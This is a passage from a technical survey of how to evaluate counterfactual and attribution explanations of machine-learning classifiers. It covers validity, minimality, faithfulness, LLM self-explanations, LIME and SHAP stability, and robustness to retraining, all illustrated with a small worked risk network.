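A counterfactual such as "With glucose of 0.5, the network would have rated you low-risk" is a claim about one input and one output, so anyone with access to the network can confirm it with a single query. It therefore seems to need less checking than a LIME explanation. Mothilal and colleagues wrote that counterfactuals are "always truthful" about the model because they report its direct outputs, whereas methods that explain a simpler model only approximate the original. That is correct for the single prediction a counterfactual reports.

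The claim doesn't explain why the class changed. In the small network, lowering the patient's glucose from 1.2 to 0.5 lowers her score by 2.1, and two thirds of that drop comes through the hidden unit that adds glucose to BMI. A second network, whose score is 3*g* − 1.8, ignores BMI. It also gives her a risk of 0.86, which falls to 0.43 when her glucose is lowered to 0.5. The counterfactual is true of both networks, so she can't tell from it whether her BMI affected the prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of language models by editing their prompts, accordingly treats an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

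A counterfactual can also be true when part of the change it describes is unnecessary. For example, if the patient had a glucose of 0.5 and an average BMI, her risk would be 0.38, which is low. She could reasonably conclude from this that she has to lose weight, although the drop in glucose is enough by itself.

As with the hospital alerts, a counterfactual can be true of the model without being true of the world. Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, generated data about fictional students from known causal equations, trained classifiers on the data and used DiCE to find counterfactuals. Putting the changed values back into the equations gave a conflicting result in 30% of cases, though the sample was only 30 cases.

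### Validity, coverage and excess distance

The first test is to submit each counterfactual to the model in use, after any rounding, in the form the reader will see. Two ratios summarise the results:

validity = counterfactuals that receive the intended class ÷ counterfactuals returned

coverage = cases with at least one valid counterfactual ÷ all cases

Suppose a method returns one counterfactual each for 60 of 100 patients, and 57 of them are valid. Its validity is 95% (57 of 60) and its coverage is 57% (57 of 100). Mothilal and colleagues use a single score, the number of distinct valid counterfactuals divided by the number requested. If ten are requested and eight of those returned are valid, but three of the eight repeat others, the score is 50%. This score is sensible for a set of alternatives, but it doesn't distinguish invalid counterfactuals from repeated or missing ones.

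Coverage also affects how to interpret average distances. A method that finds no counterfactuals for patients far from the decision boundary will appear to make smaller changes than one that finds them for every patient, because its average leaves out the patients who need the largest changes.

To test minimality, compare the counterfactual *x*′ with the nearest valid one, *x*\*:

excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*)

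For this patient, DiCE's loss function favours lowering glucose to 0. This change is valid, but it moves her 1.2 units when just over 0.6 would have been enough, an excess of about 0.6.

Finding *x*\* is the difficult step. An exact solver can find it for small networks, and if a table has few possible rows, the model can be queried on all of them. Otherwise, the best available comparison is the closest valid counterfactual that any method has found. This gives a lower bound on the excess, since an even closer counterfactual may exist.

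Undoing the changes one at a time, as when auditing a change of race, takes less computation, but passing this test doesn't prove that a counterfactual is minimal. For the counterfactual with glucose of 0.9 and average BMI, restoring the original glucose gives a score of 0.6 and restoring the original BMI gives 0.9, both high-risk. Neither change can be undone alone, but together they total 0.9 units, 50% more than the shortest route.

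### Imitating the classifier from a few counterfactuals

Mothilal and colleagues also tested how well a reader could infer the model's predictions for cases near the original input. They simulated the reader with a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the class of the most similar example. The classifier's only examples were the original input and one to ten counterfactuals.

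The researchers ran this test on four datasets: census incomes, LendingClub loans, German credit and COMPAS reoffending. Around each original input, they drew 1,000 random points within each of three distances (0.5, 1 and 2 times the median absolute deviation of the numerical features) and compared the imitator's predicted classes with the classifier's. They tested LIME's linear formula, fitted to 5,000 rows, the same way.

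The score was F1 for the counterfactual class, which combines precision (the share of points assigned to the class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's points that the imitator finds). On the income data, with four counterfactuals and the smallest distance, DiCE scored 0.44 and LIME 0.19. DiCE also scored higher in most other configurations. An exception was LendingClub at the smallest distance with ten counterfactuals, where DiCE missed so many of the class's points that its F1 fell below LIME's. DiCE's precision was still higher there, at 0.61 against LIME's 0.19, because LIME assigned most points to the counterfactual class.

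This is decent evidence that a few examples can convey as much about nearby predictions as LIME's formula does, but weaker evidence that they convey a lot, since an F1 of 0.44 is low. The points were also less local than the distances suggest, because categorical features could take any value. Six of the eight income features are categorical, so a "nearby" person could have a different occupation, race and marital status.

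The test also favours counterfactuals that go twice as far as necessary, as the small network shows. A nearest-neighbour model with two examples puts its boundary halfway between them. Given the patient and a nearly minimal counterfactual with glucose of 0.59, it puts the boundary at about 0.9, well short of the true crossing at 0.6. Given the counterfactual with glucose of 0, it puts the boundary at exactly 0.6. Even then, the nearest-neighbour model wrongly ignores BMI, because both of its examples have the same BMI. It would classify someone with glucose of 0.59 and BMI of 1 as low-risk, although the network gives her 0.68.

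A high score here therefore doesn't show that a counterfactual is minimal, and a method can score lower because it locates the boundary precisely. Mothilal and colleagues regarded the imitator as a proxy and left the experiment with people for later work.

### Resembling what the model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues proposed a stricter standard. Their three very different "sevens" were all valid, so they could not use validity to tell which best described the classifier. They called a counterfactual faithful only if it follows the distribution of inputs that the model has learned to associate with the target class, which is a narrower definition of faithfulness than usual.

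A classifier doesn't normally produce examples of a class, but its scores can steer a sampler towards some. The sampler begins with a random input *x*₀ and repeats the step

*x*_{j+1} = *x*_j − (ε²/2) ∇*E*(*x*_j) + ε*r*_j

The energy *E* is the negative of the model's raw score for the target class, ∇*E* is its slope, ε sets the step size and *r*_j is random noise. Each step moves the input towards a higher score for the class, while the noise keeps the samples from all ending at one point. After many steps from many starting points, the samples approximate what the model has learned about the class. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from them:

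unfaithfulness(*x*′) = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*x*′ − *x̂*_i‖

where *x̂*₁ … *x̂*_n are the samples. Replacing them with real members of the target class gives a matching measure of implausibility.

Altmeyer and colleagues also built a search method, ECCCo, that aims at this standard. It adds two penalties to the usual terms for class and distance. One is the energy, and the other grows when the model cannot confidently settle on a single class. They compared it with Wachter's method and with REVISE, which searches the latent space of a separate generative model. These are their results on a table of California house prices, where lower is better throughout:

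| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

A joint energy model learns to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. For these models, ECCCo's counterfactuals were closer than Wachter's both to the samples and to real homes. For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were only about 9% closer to the samples than Wachter's, and they were much further from real homes. Altmeyer and colleagues see this as the method working properly, because a faithful counterfactual should look odd if the network has learned the data poorly, and REVISE's realistic one would hide the problem.

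That argument is persuasive for a developer who wants to know whether to trust a model, but the measure has weaknesses. ECCCo scores best on it, but ECCCo lowers the same energy that guides the sampler, so the test resembles the method. Average distance is also a crude summary of the samples. If they form two equal clusters, a point in the empty space halfway between them scores as well as a point at the centre of either.

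A more basic problem is that many classifiers have learned nothing definite about what a class looks like. The small network, for example, was meant only to separate low-risk patients from the others. Its score for low risk stops improving once glucose is below average and the two features add up to less than 1. From there the sampler has no slope to follow, so it drifts at random and eventually reaches impossible glucose values such as −6.

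The standard also conflicts with minimality. Altmeyer and colleagues found that counterfactuals closer to the original tended to score worse on faithfulness, which is expected because a case just over the boundary is rarely typical of its new class. The small network does switch its prediction at a glucose of 0.59, so that counterfactual is accurate however far it is from the samples. It makes more sense to report this measure separately, as typicality for the model, than to use it to judge whether a counterfactual is accurate.

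The sampler needs the model's gradients, so it can't be used with decision trees or with models that only return predictions. *Metrics to Ascertain the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Yücel, 2024) proposes alternative measures intended to work with any type of model.

### Asking a second classifier

Researchers who work with images often worry that a counterfactual is really an adversarial example that fools only one network. A common check is to show the changed image to another classifier. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, trained the second classifier separately to imitate the first, then calculated

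non-adversarial rate = changes that switch both classifiers ÷ changes that switch the first

A related measure, the non-adversarial flip rate, divides the same numerator by the number of inputs tested, so it also falls when a method fails to switch the first classifier. On synthetic pictures of squares, 33% of the changes from DiME, an older method, that switched the first classifier also switched the second, compared with 93% for another method, SCE.

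This tests whether a change works on other models, not whether the counterfactual is true of this one. Suppose a second network for the patient's data has its boundary at 3*g* + 2*b* = 2.8 instead of 3. That network still classifies her as high-risk at a glucose of 0.59, so the near-minimal counterfactual fails the check, while the needlessly large drop to 0 passes. Small differences like this are normal. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) found that models with similar predictive performance can differ substantially in whether nearby changes switch the class and in how far an input has to move.

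Like the consensus score for attributions, the check also penalises a true report of a fault that only one network has, such as reliance on patient ID numbers. Training the second classifier to imitate the first, as Bender and colleagues did, reduces this problem because the imitator may pick up the same fault. The check would still tend to filter out whatever is peculiar to the original's weights, and those peculiarities matter to someone auditing that model.

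Passing the check also proves less than it seems to, because, as Bender and colleagues point out, a meaningless pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would get a perfect score. They therefore give more weight to whether the counterfactuals help to repair a faulty classifier. Their experiments used only images, so the percentages are weak evidence about tabular data.

### Language models asked for their own counterfactuals

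A language model can act as a classifier too, and a user can simply ask it what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed a test in which they could measure the excess distance of such answers exactly. They built three tables containing every permitted combination of a few features:

- **Income:** 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 rows. The model predicts whether the person earns over $50,000.
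- **House prices:** floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, or 1,600 rows. The threshold is $1.5 million.
- **Heart disease:** age, sex, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol, or 1,936 rows.

The researchers wrote every row as a question in words and put it to each model. The answers formed a complete map of that model's decision boundary, so the nearest valid counterfactual was always known. For each row, they then asked the model to revise the row so that its answer would be the opposite, and looked up the revised row in the map. The test concerns only the model's own predictions, so it didn't matter whether the real person had heart disease.

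The distance measure was Gower distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results over all features, giving a maximum of 1. In the heart table, blood pressure has a range of 70, so lowering it from 150 to 130 is a change of 20/70. If the other three features stay the same, averaging over all four gives a distance of about 0.07.

The open prompt asked only for a revision that would change the answer. The minimal prompt asked for the smallest such revision and included instructions for calculating the distance. Each cell below gives validity, then the mean excess distance of the valid revisions.

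| Model | Income, open | Income, minimal | Houses, open | Houses, minimal | Heart, open | Heart, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99%, 0.15 | 50%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.32 | 15%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.19 | 32%, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 0.14 | 15%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.41 | 10%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.30 | 25%, 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89%, 0.11 | 11%, 0.01 | 92%, 0.35 | 13%, 0.01 | 94%, 0.41 | 34%, 0.02 |
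| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93%, 0.06 | 10%, 0.01 | 78%, 0.30 | 21%, 0.03 | 91%, 0.30 | 25%, 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100%, 0.11 | 67%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.37 | 18%, 0.07 | 100%, 0.47 | 23%, 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99%, 0.15 | 52%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.38 | 19%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.34 | 19%, 0.01 |
| o3 | 100%, 0.16 | 50%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.42 | 40%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.50 | 32%, 0.02 |

With the open prompt, the models nearly always switched their own prediction, but they made huge changes to the input to do so. An excess of 0.50 is equivalent to moving two of the four heart features across their entire range unnecessarily. When o3 had to raise its predicted price for a house above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time. That counterfactual is valid but reveals almost nothing about the point at which o3's prediction changes.

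With the minimal prompt, most answers did not cross the decision boundary. A clinician who relied on one would wrongly believe that a small drop in blood pressure changes the prediction. The small excess distances in these columns make the models look better than they are, because they cover only the valid answers, and a small edit is valid mainly when the case was already close to the boundary.

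The exact-match rate avoids this selection because it is the share of all rows for which the model found a nearest valid counterfactual. It averaged 2.9% with the open prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. The best single result was 31.5%, by Gemma on the income table.

Mayne and colleagues varied the set-up to check whether the result held. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, changed little. They also tried twenty rewordings of each prompt on Llama with the house prices, and none gave answers that were both valid and minimal. Three other distance measures gave the same pattern for Llama. They report using house prices for this last check, but its baseline figures are identical to those for income.

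They then tested two possible causes. Shifts in the boundary between conversations explain little, because 91.4% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid across all 50 wordings of the income question. To check whether the models could calculate distance, they asked which of four houses was closest to a given one. Four models were right between 58% and 72% of the time, so arithmetic may have held them back. But o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek models at least 98% of the time, and these three still failed the main task.

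The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model, Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to do so. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive, as though some outside system would set the price. When they instructed it to propose at least five candidates and predict its own answer to each, validity on the house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the predictions were often wrong. They suggest that models don't learn this skill because training never rewards them for predicting what they would answer in a separate conversation. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

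### Newer evidence on self-explanation

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. Later studies changed the task, so they don't show whether current models would pass the grid test.

The closest follow-up is *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026). It asked ten Llama and Qwen models to reverse their own verdicts by making minimal edits to film reviews and to passages that either support a given statement or don't. With the basic prompt, validity on the reviews ranged from 3% for the smallest Llama to 94% for the largest Qwen, and each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

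The results for text look much better than those for tables. A likely reason is that replacing "dull" with "engaging" reverses a review, with no need to find a numerical threshold. Newer technology doesn't explain the difference, because the models are from the same generation as those in the grid test. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, which they say doesn't establish that the edits were truly minimal. Asking a model to name the decisive words first usually produced edits closer to the original, but it didn't reliably make them more valid.

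Results were worse on clinical questions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models produced 900 counterfactuals, of which 25.3% were valid. The rate was about 65% for MedGemma, a medical model, which implies roughly 17% for the other five. Of the invalid counterfactuals, 57% made a medically reasonable change that didn't alter the answer, and another 26% made too dramatic a change. Because this definition of validity limits the size of the change, the 25.3% isn't comparable with the validity figures above.

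The most encouraging results come from a test of ordinary written explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven datasets, among them heart disease and diabetes. A second language model saw the first one's answer for one case and had to predict its answer for a real case that differed in at most two features. It did this with and without the explanation, and the score was

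gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors. The actual reductions in error ranged from 11% to 37%, and the diabetes dataset had the highest average, 43%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the answer wrong.

Like DiCE's nearest-neighbour test, this test measures what a reader could infer about similar cases. It doesn't require a model to find its own decision boundary, so the results are compatible with the failures on the grids. Self-knowledge also seems to be a small part of what makes these explanations useful, because the gain was only 2 to 4 percentage points lower when a model from another family explained the same answer.

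## Checking stability under reruns, small input changes and retraining

A stability test changes one thing, computes the explanation again and measures the difference. Common tests rerun the explanation method, slightly change the input or retrain the model. An explanation can be stable under one of these changes and unstable under another, so calling it "stable" means little without naming the test.

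| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The method's random numbers | Patient and model | Part of the explanation is sampling noise |
| Small input change | The patient's values, slightly | Model, and preferably the random numbers | The explanation may not hold for similar patients, or the model itself changes behaviour there |
| Retraining | The model | Patient | Advice based on the old model may fail under the new one |

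### Running the same explanation again

Default LIME makes up 5,000 new rows every time it runs, so two runs on the same patient can give different coefficients and even list different features. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed one index for the features and another for the coefficients. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares every pair of runs:

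VSI = average over all pairs of runs of (features that both runs selected ÷ features per run)

Suppose the software shows the top two features for a patient, and three runs select {glucose, BMI}, {glucose, age} and {glucose, BMI}. The first and third runs match, so that pair of runs scores 1. The other two pairs share only glucose and score 0.5 each, so the VSI, which is the average over the pairs, is 0.67.

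LEAF, the testing framework from *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, has a similar measure called reiteration similarity. It divides the number of features two runs share by the number of distinct features across both runs. Two runs that share only glucose have three distinct features between them, so they score 0.33, and the average for the same three runs drops to 0.56. Readers therefore can't directly compare a VSI from one study with a reiteration similarity from another.

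Both scores also need to be compared with chance. If two runs each pick *p* of *d* features at random, their expected VSI is *p*/*d*. When each run picks two features from glucose, BMI and age, that is 2/3, so the 0.67 above is what random selection would give on average. With 20 features, random selection would give 0.10 on average, and 0.67 would be substantial agreement.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) is the share of pairs of runs whose 95% confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap, averaged over the features. A low CSI means that the same feature gets clearly different weights in different runs. A high CSI doesn't necessarily mean that the coefficients vary little. If the intervals are accurate, those of two independent runs will overlap about 99.4% of the time, however wide they are. For example, cutting LIME's sample from 5,000 rows to 200 would make the coefficients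 vary five times as much and the intervals five times as wide, so the CSI would hardly change. The standard deviation of each coefficient across runs is therefore worth reporting as well.

A low CSI then mainly indicates that the intervals are too narrow. A narrow kernel can cause this, because the variance formula counts every row in full even when most rows have almost no weight. Visani and colleagues saw low stability in such a case when they ran LIME ten times on one borrower, explaining a boosted-tree model of loan defaults trained on Italian data with 20 features. The runs agreed with suitable settings, but each gave a different explanation when the kernel width and ridge penalty were badly chosen. Ten runs and both indices took less than 12 seconds on a laptop, so there is little reason to rely on a single run.

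LEAF ran LIME and KernelSHAP 50 times on each of 100 cases from four tabular datasets, and both explainers gave the least consistent explanations for a neural network and a support vector machine. KernelSHAP was perfectly stable on the dataset with ten features because it could evaluate all 1,024 subsets of them. Fifteen features form 32,768 subsets, but the software's default limit would be 2,078, so KernelSHAP has to sample. On the three larger datasets, it was no more reliably stable than LIME.

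Stability can be far worse when there are very many columns. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) explained models that predict how a process will end from its sequence of events. They used ten cases from each of 22 datasets, with ten random seeds per case. LIME's average VSI ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 for neural networks and from 0.64 to 0.98 for boosted trees. The 0.28 came from the dataset with the longest sequences, where LIME scored 0.85 for the trees.

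Large event sets also inflate some of the better scores for networks. Yaacov and colleagues calculated the VSI on the set of top-ranked events that was sufficient to determine the prediction. On five related datasets, LIME's sets contained 65% to 89% of the events in a sequence and its VSI was between 0.59 and 0.83, roughly what random sets of that size would score. The paper's causal method scored between 0.70 and 1.00 for the networks. It works mostly from a fixed collection of training records and adds only 100 random samples, so less can vary between runs.

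### What more samples can fix

LIME's sampling noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows. Suppose the coefficients for BMI and age converge to 0.05 and 0.04, and each has a standard error of 0.01 with the default 5,000 rows. Age will then outrank BMI in about 24% of runs. This falls to 8% with 20,000 rows and 0.2% with 80,000. Each row requires a prediction from the classifier, so using 80,000 rows takes 16 times as many predictions as the default. Averaging 16 default runs takes the same number of predictions and has about the same effect. If the two features tie exactly, adding rows won't make their order stable, and the software should show both.

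Using more rows doesn't change the value a coefficient settles on. With 5,000 rows, LIME's coefficients for the small network's patient already vary little between runs, each with a standard deviation of about 0.004, so repeated runs keep giving BMI a misleading coefficient close to zero.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found the same kind of error in a controlled experiment. They divided artificial data into six regions with a decision tree and made three of the eight features matter within each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case per region. LIME's choice of features varied between runs, but it tended to pick those that separated the regions, even where other features mattered locally. In the one region where they tried drawing the rows ten times closer to the case, LIME found the right features.

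In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also used LIME to explain a random forest that imitates COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. LIME kept selecting the same features over 50 runs, including race and age, and they called the explanations trustworthy partly for that reason. That judgement is too generous, because their own results on artificial data show that LIME can repeatedly favour the wrong features. Visani and colleagues were more careful, warning that an explanation can agree across runs and still match the model poorly.

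*OptiLIME* (2020) therefore balances stability against closeness of fit. But it measures fit by R², which can be high even when the surrogate doesn't match the model's behavior near the patient.

### Shifting the input slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a standard measure for small input changes in 2018, the local Lipschitz estimate. In the form that Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) use in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, it is

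Lip(*x*) = max ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here φ(*x*) is the list of attributions for the patient, and the maximum runs over a sample of slightly changed versions *x*′ of the patient's data. A value of 0 means none of the changes affected the explanation. A value of 10 means one of them moved the attributions ten times as far as it moved the input. The value depends on the units of the attributions and the input, so values are comparable only between explanations on the same scale.

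Default LIME can score extremely well or badly on this measure because its coefficients depend only on the patient's bins. For the patient with glucose of 1.2, any BMI between 0 and 0.67 gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If her BMI rises from 0.66 to 0.68, she moves into the next bin. The network's predicted risk goes from 0.87 to 0.88, but LIME's coefficient for BMI jumps from −0.01 to about 0.18. The change in the explanation is more than nine times the change in the input. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that jumps like this could explain why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME unstable.

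Small perturbations will cross the edges for only a few patients, so an average can hide the problem. Evaluations should also report the worst cases.

Sampling noise can also inflate the measure. If *x* and *x*′ differ by 0.001 and LIME draws fresh rows for each, a difference of 0.005 between the two coefficients is ordinary noise, but the formula gives 5. With the same noise, halving the distance would double the result. The simplest remedy is to use the same random seed for both explanations. If the software doesn't allow this, the tester can explain the unchanged patient several times to measure the noise, then check how much of the difference exceeds it.

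### Why studies disagree about LIME's stability

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results. Pereira and colleagues changed each case slightly 20 times and averaged the change in its explanation. LIME was much more stable than KernelSHAP in every group of models they tested. In one group, the average changes were 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for KernelSHAP.

Văduva and colleagues found SHAP more stable than LIME. They added 3% random noise to the numerical columns of three business tables and calculated a score they call the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES):

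CIES = max(0, 1 − average weighted change in the attributions ÷ weighted size of the original attributions)

Each feature's weight is proportional to 1/rank, so with two features the first gets 2/3 and the second 1/3. When the small network's patient crosses the BMI edge, the weighted change is about 0.19 × 1/3 = 0.063. The weighted size of her original explanation is 0.29, so the CIES is about 0.78. Across four kinds of tree model trained on the original data, average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.83 for LIME and from 0.81 to 0.97 for SHAP.

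Much of the conflict probably comes from the two versions of SHAP. Pereira and colleagues used KernelSHAP with 200 samples, so their measured changes include noise that would appear even if the input stayed the same. Văduva and colleagues used an algorithm that calculates Shapley values for trees exactly, without sampling. Their LIME explanations still relied on random sampling, and the published procedure has no step that fixes the random seed, so variation between reruns probably contributed to LIME's lower scores.

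The scores also differ in that CIES divides the change by the size of the explanation. Without that division, a method with tiny coefficients will look stable because they change by only small amounts. This may have helped LIME in Pereira and colleagues' study, where the kernel width was only 0.1 and the ridge penalty could have pushed the coefficients towards zero. Binning is less likely to have helped, because their software perturbed each case with Gaussian noise and they describe no binning step. In the group mentioned above, LIME's mean score for the largest change was 0.172, which is lower than its mean score for the average change. A maximum can't be below an average over the same perturbations, so the two scores must have been calculated from different perturbations.

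One problem with CIES is that it standardizes the columns before adding noise in proportion to each value, so a patient whose glucose is close to average gets almost no noise in that column. The scores also depend heavily on the rank weights. For one model of employee departures, LIME scored 0.52 with rank weights and 0.05 with equal weights. Văduva and colleagues argue that rank weighting discriminates better between models because the rank-weighted SHAP scores differed significantly from the equal-weight scores in all 24 comparisons, but that difference does not show which weighting is better.

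Rank weights seem reasonable if readers see only the top few features. Random forests and CatBoost, a type of boosted-tree model, had nearly equal average CIES scores, 0.93 and 0.92. On a Lipschitz score rescaled so that 1 is perfectly stable, random forests scored 0.84 and CatBoost scored 0.31. Văduva and colleagues attribute the gap to large swings in unimportant features, which the Lipschitz estimate counts in full. Those swings matter more if readers see every feature.

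Neither study included neural networks. The results from LEAF and from Yaacov and colleagues cover them, but only for reruns, so they don't show how explanations of networks respond to small input changes.

### Retraining the model

Organisations retrain their models as new data arrives, often after people have already received explanations. To test what happens to a counterfactual, store it, retrain the model and query the new model with the stored values:

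failure rate = counterfactuals that lose the intended class ÷ counterfactuals that were valid before retraining

The retrained model can differ from the original only in its random starting weights, or also in its training data. Changing only the starting weights shows how much the decision boundary's position depends on that random choice. Changing the data as well is closer to how models are retrained in practice.

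For the small network's patient, a glucose of 0.59 gives a valid counterfactual, with a score of −0.03 and a risk of 0.49. Suppose refitting moves the constant in the network's formula from −1 to −0.9. The score becomes 0.07 and the risk 0.52, so a patient who followed the advice exactly is still high-risk. The counterfactual with a glucose of 0.5 remains valid, with a risk of 0.45.

LIME's explanation would hardly change. Moving the constant by 0.1 changes any predicted risk by at most 0.025. Each default coefficient is a difference between two average predictions, so it can move by at most 0.05. Garreau and von Luxburg proved more generally that, once sampling noise is gone, a small change in a model's predictions causes only a limited change in LIME's coefficients. Counterfactuals have no similar bound because a counterfactual's class depends on a threshold, and methods that search for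 the smallest change put it right next to that threshold.

Placing a counterfactual further past the boundary gives some protection against retraining. The table shows how often each counterfactual would fail if retraining changed only the constant, by a normally distributed amount centred on zero.

| Counterfactual glucose | Reduction from 1.2 | Score | Failures if the constant's standard deviation is 0.1 | Failures if it is 0.2 |
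|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.03 | 38% | 44% |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 7% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.60 | almost none | 0.1% |

Here a slightly larger reduction in glucose gives much more protection against a rise in the constant. But when glucose falls below 0.4, the second hidden unit switches off and further reductions lower the score only a third as fast. Below 0 the score stops falling, so no reduction in glucose can protect her against a rise of more than 1 in the constant.

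In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested counterfactuals on networks retrained from different starting weights or with one training case removed. The counterfactuals often no longer produced the intended prediction, and choosing ones further from the original input did not reliably fix this. Validity depended more on whether the original model was confident at the counterfactual and its output changed slowly nearby, so their method searches for points where both are true. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) developed a related measure and proved that counterfactuals with a high enough value stay valid with high probability, provided the new model's predictions on realistic cases don't change too much. A change in the patient population could break that assumption, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

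A developer who can retrain the model many times can get a simpler guarantee. If a counterfactual chosen in advance remains valid in all 59 independently retrained models, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%, because a counterfactual with a failure rate of 5% or more would pass all 59 tests less than 5% of the time. This guarantee covers only further retraining of the same kind. It does not apply if the 59 models were trained on this year's patients and the next model will be trained on next year's.

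The same margin protects people who don't hit the target exactly. With a mean glucose of 120 mg/dl and a standard deviation of 30, the boundary for this patient is at 138 mg/dl, and the counterfactual of 0.59 is only 0.3 mg/dl below it. If her measured glucose varies around the target with a standard deviation of 3 mg/dl, it will be above the boundary 46% of the time. Aiming for 0.5 reduces this to 16%. Adding noise to the counterfactual and querying the model again tests for this problem. Bakir and colleagues' robustness score for DiCE-Extended adds noise but doesn't query the model again. It converts the counterfactual and its noisy copy to zeros and ones and measures their overlap, so it can't detect whether the noisy copy has changed class.

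Retraining can also make a model's explanations less stable. Văduva and colleagues retrained their models after adding synthetic examples of the rarer class, a common way to correct imbalanced data. For a boosted-tree model of employee departures, accuracy rose from 0.864 to 0.874, but the average CIES of its SHAP explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and some employees' explanations scored 0.

### When a good explanation has to change

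An explanation can be stable without being faithful to the model. The clinic software that gave every high-risk patient the same explanation would get a perfect score on all the measures of agreement above, because its explanation ignored both the patient and the model.

A faithful explanation can't always do as well. For example, two patients might both have glucose of 1.2 but BMIs of −0.19 and −0.21. The second hidden unit is on for the first patient and off for the second, so the correct slopes for glucose and BMI are 3 and 2 for the first patient and 1 and 0 for the second. The attributions differ by 2.83 and the patients by 0.02, which gives a Lipschitz estimate of 141. Smoothing the explanation would lower this estimate by making the slopes wrong for at least one patient. Before blaming the explainer for a jump, a tester should therefore query the model on both sides and check whether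 the model's behaviour changes there.

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved a stricter limit for attributions used as advice on how to change a prediction. No attribution method can satisfy two reasonable requirements for every model. First, whenever a person could get the result she wants by making a change of limited size, the attribution must point in the direction of such a change. Second, the attribution must vary continuously with the input, without jumps.

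A model with one feature is enough to show the conflict. Suppose it predicts high risk between −1 and 1 and low risk outside that range, and that people can change their value by at most 1.2. Someone at −0.5 can reach low risk only by moving down, so her attribution must be negative, while someone at 0.5 can reach it only by moving up and needs a positive one. If the attribution varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere between them. A person at that point could also reach low risk, but an attribution of zero gives her no direction. To avoid this, the attribution would have to jump from negative to positive without passing through zero.

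Counterfactuals have the same problem. In this model, the closest counterfactual for someone at −0.01 is just below −1, while for someone at 0.01 it is just above 1, so two nearly identical people get opposite advice even though both pieces of advice are correct.

The theorem shows only that this choice is unavoidable for some models. In the small network, lowering glucose far enough makes any high-risk patient low-risk, so an attribution that always points towards lower glucose never jumps and never points the wrong way, although some patients would need an unrealistically large change. Fokkema and colleagues also describe how to avoid the conflict by returning a set of attributions instead of one. In the one-feature model, people near the middle could then see both the route down and the route up, and a small change in their value would no longer reverse the advice.

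## Checking whether a counterfactual is plausible and can be acted on

A counterfactual can be true of the model and remain true after retraining, but still be useless. If the patient in the small network example lowered her glucose from 1.2 to −3, the network would predict a risk of 0.27, well within the low-risk class. But on the scale used earlier, a glucose of −3 is 30 mg/dl, a level at which people can lose consciousness. A counterfactual therefore needs to be plausible, and if it is meant as advice, it also needs to be actionable, meaning that the person could make the change.

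### Measuring closeness to real data

The simplest measure of plausibility averages the distances from the counterfactual *x*′ to the *k* nearest records in the training data:

implausibility(*x*′) = (1/*k*) Σ *d*(*x*′, *x*_i)

*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses this formula, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses a version of it called "closeness".

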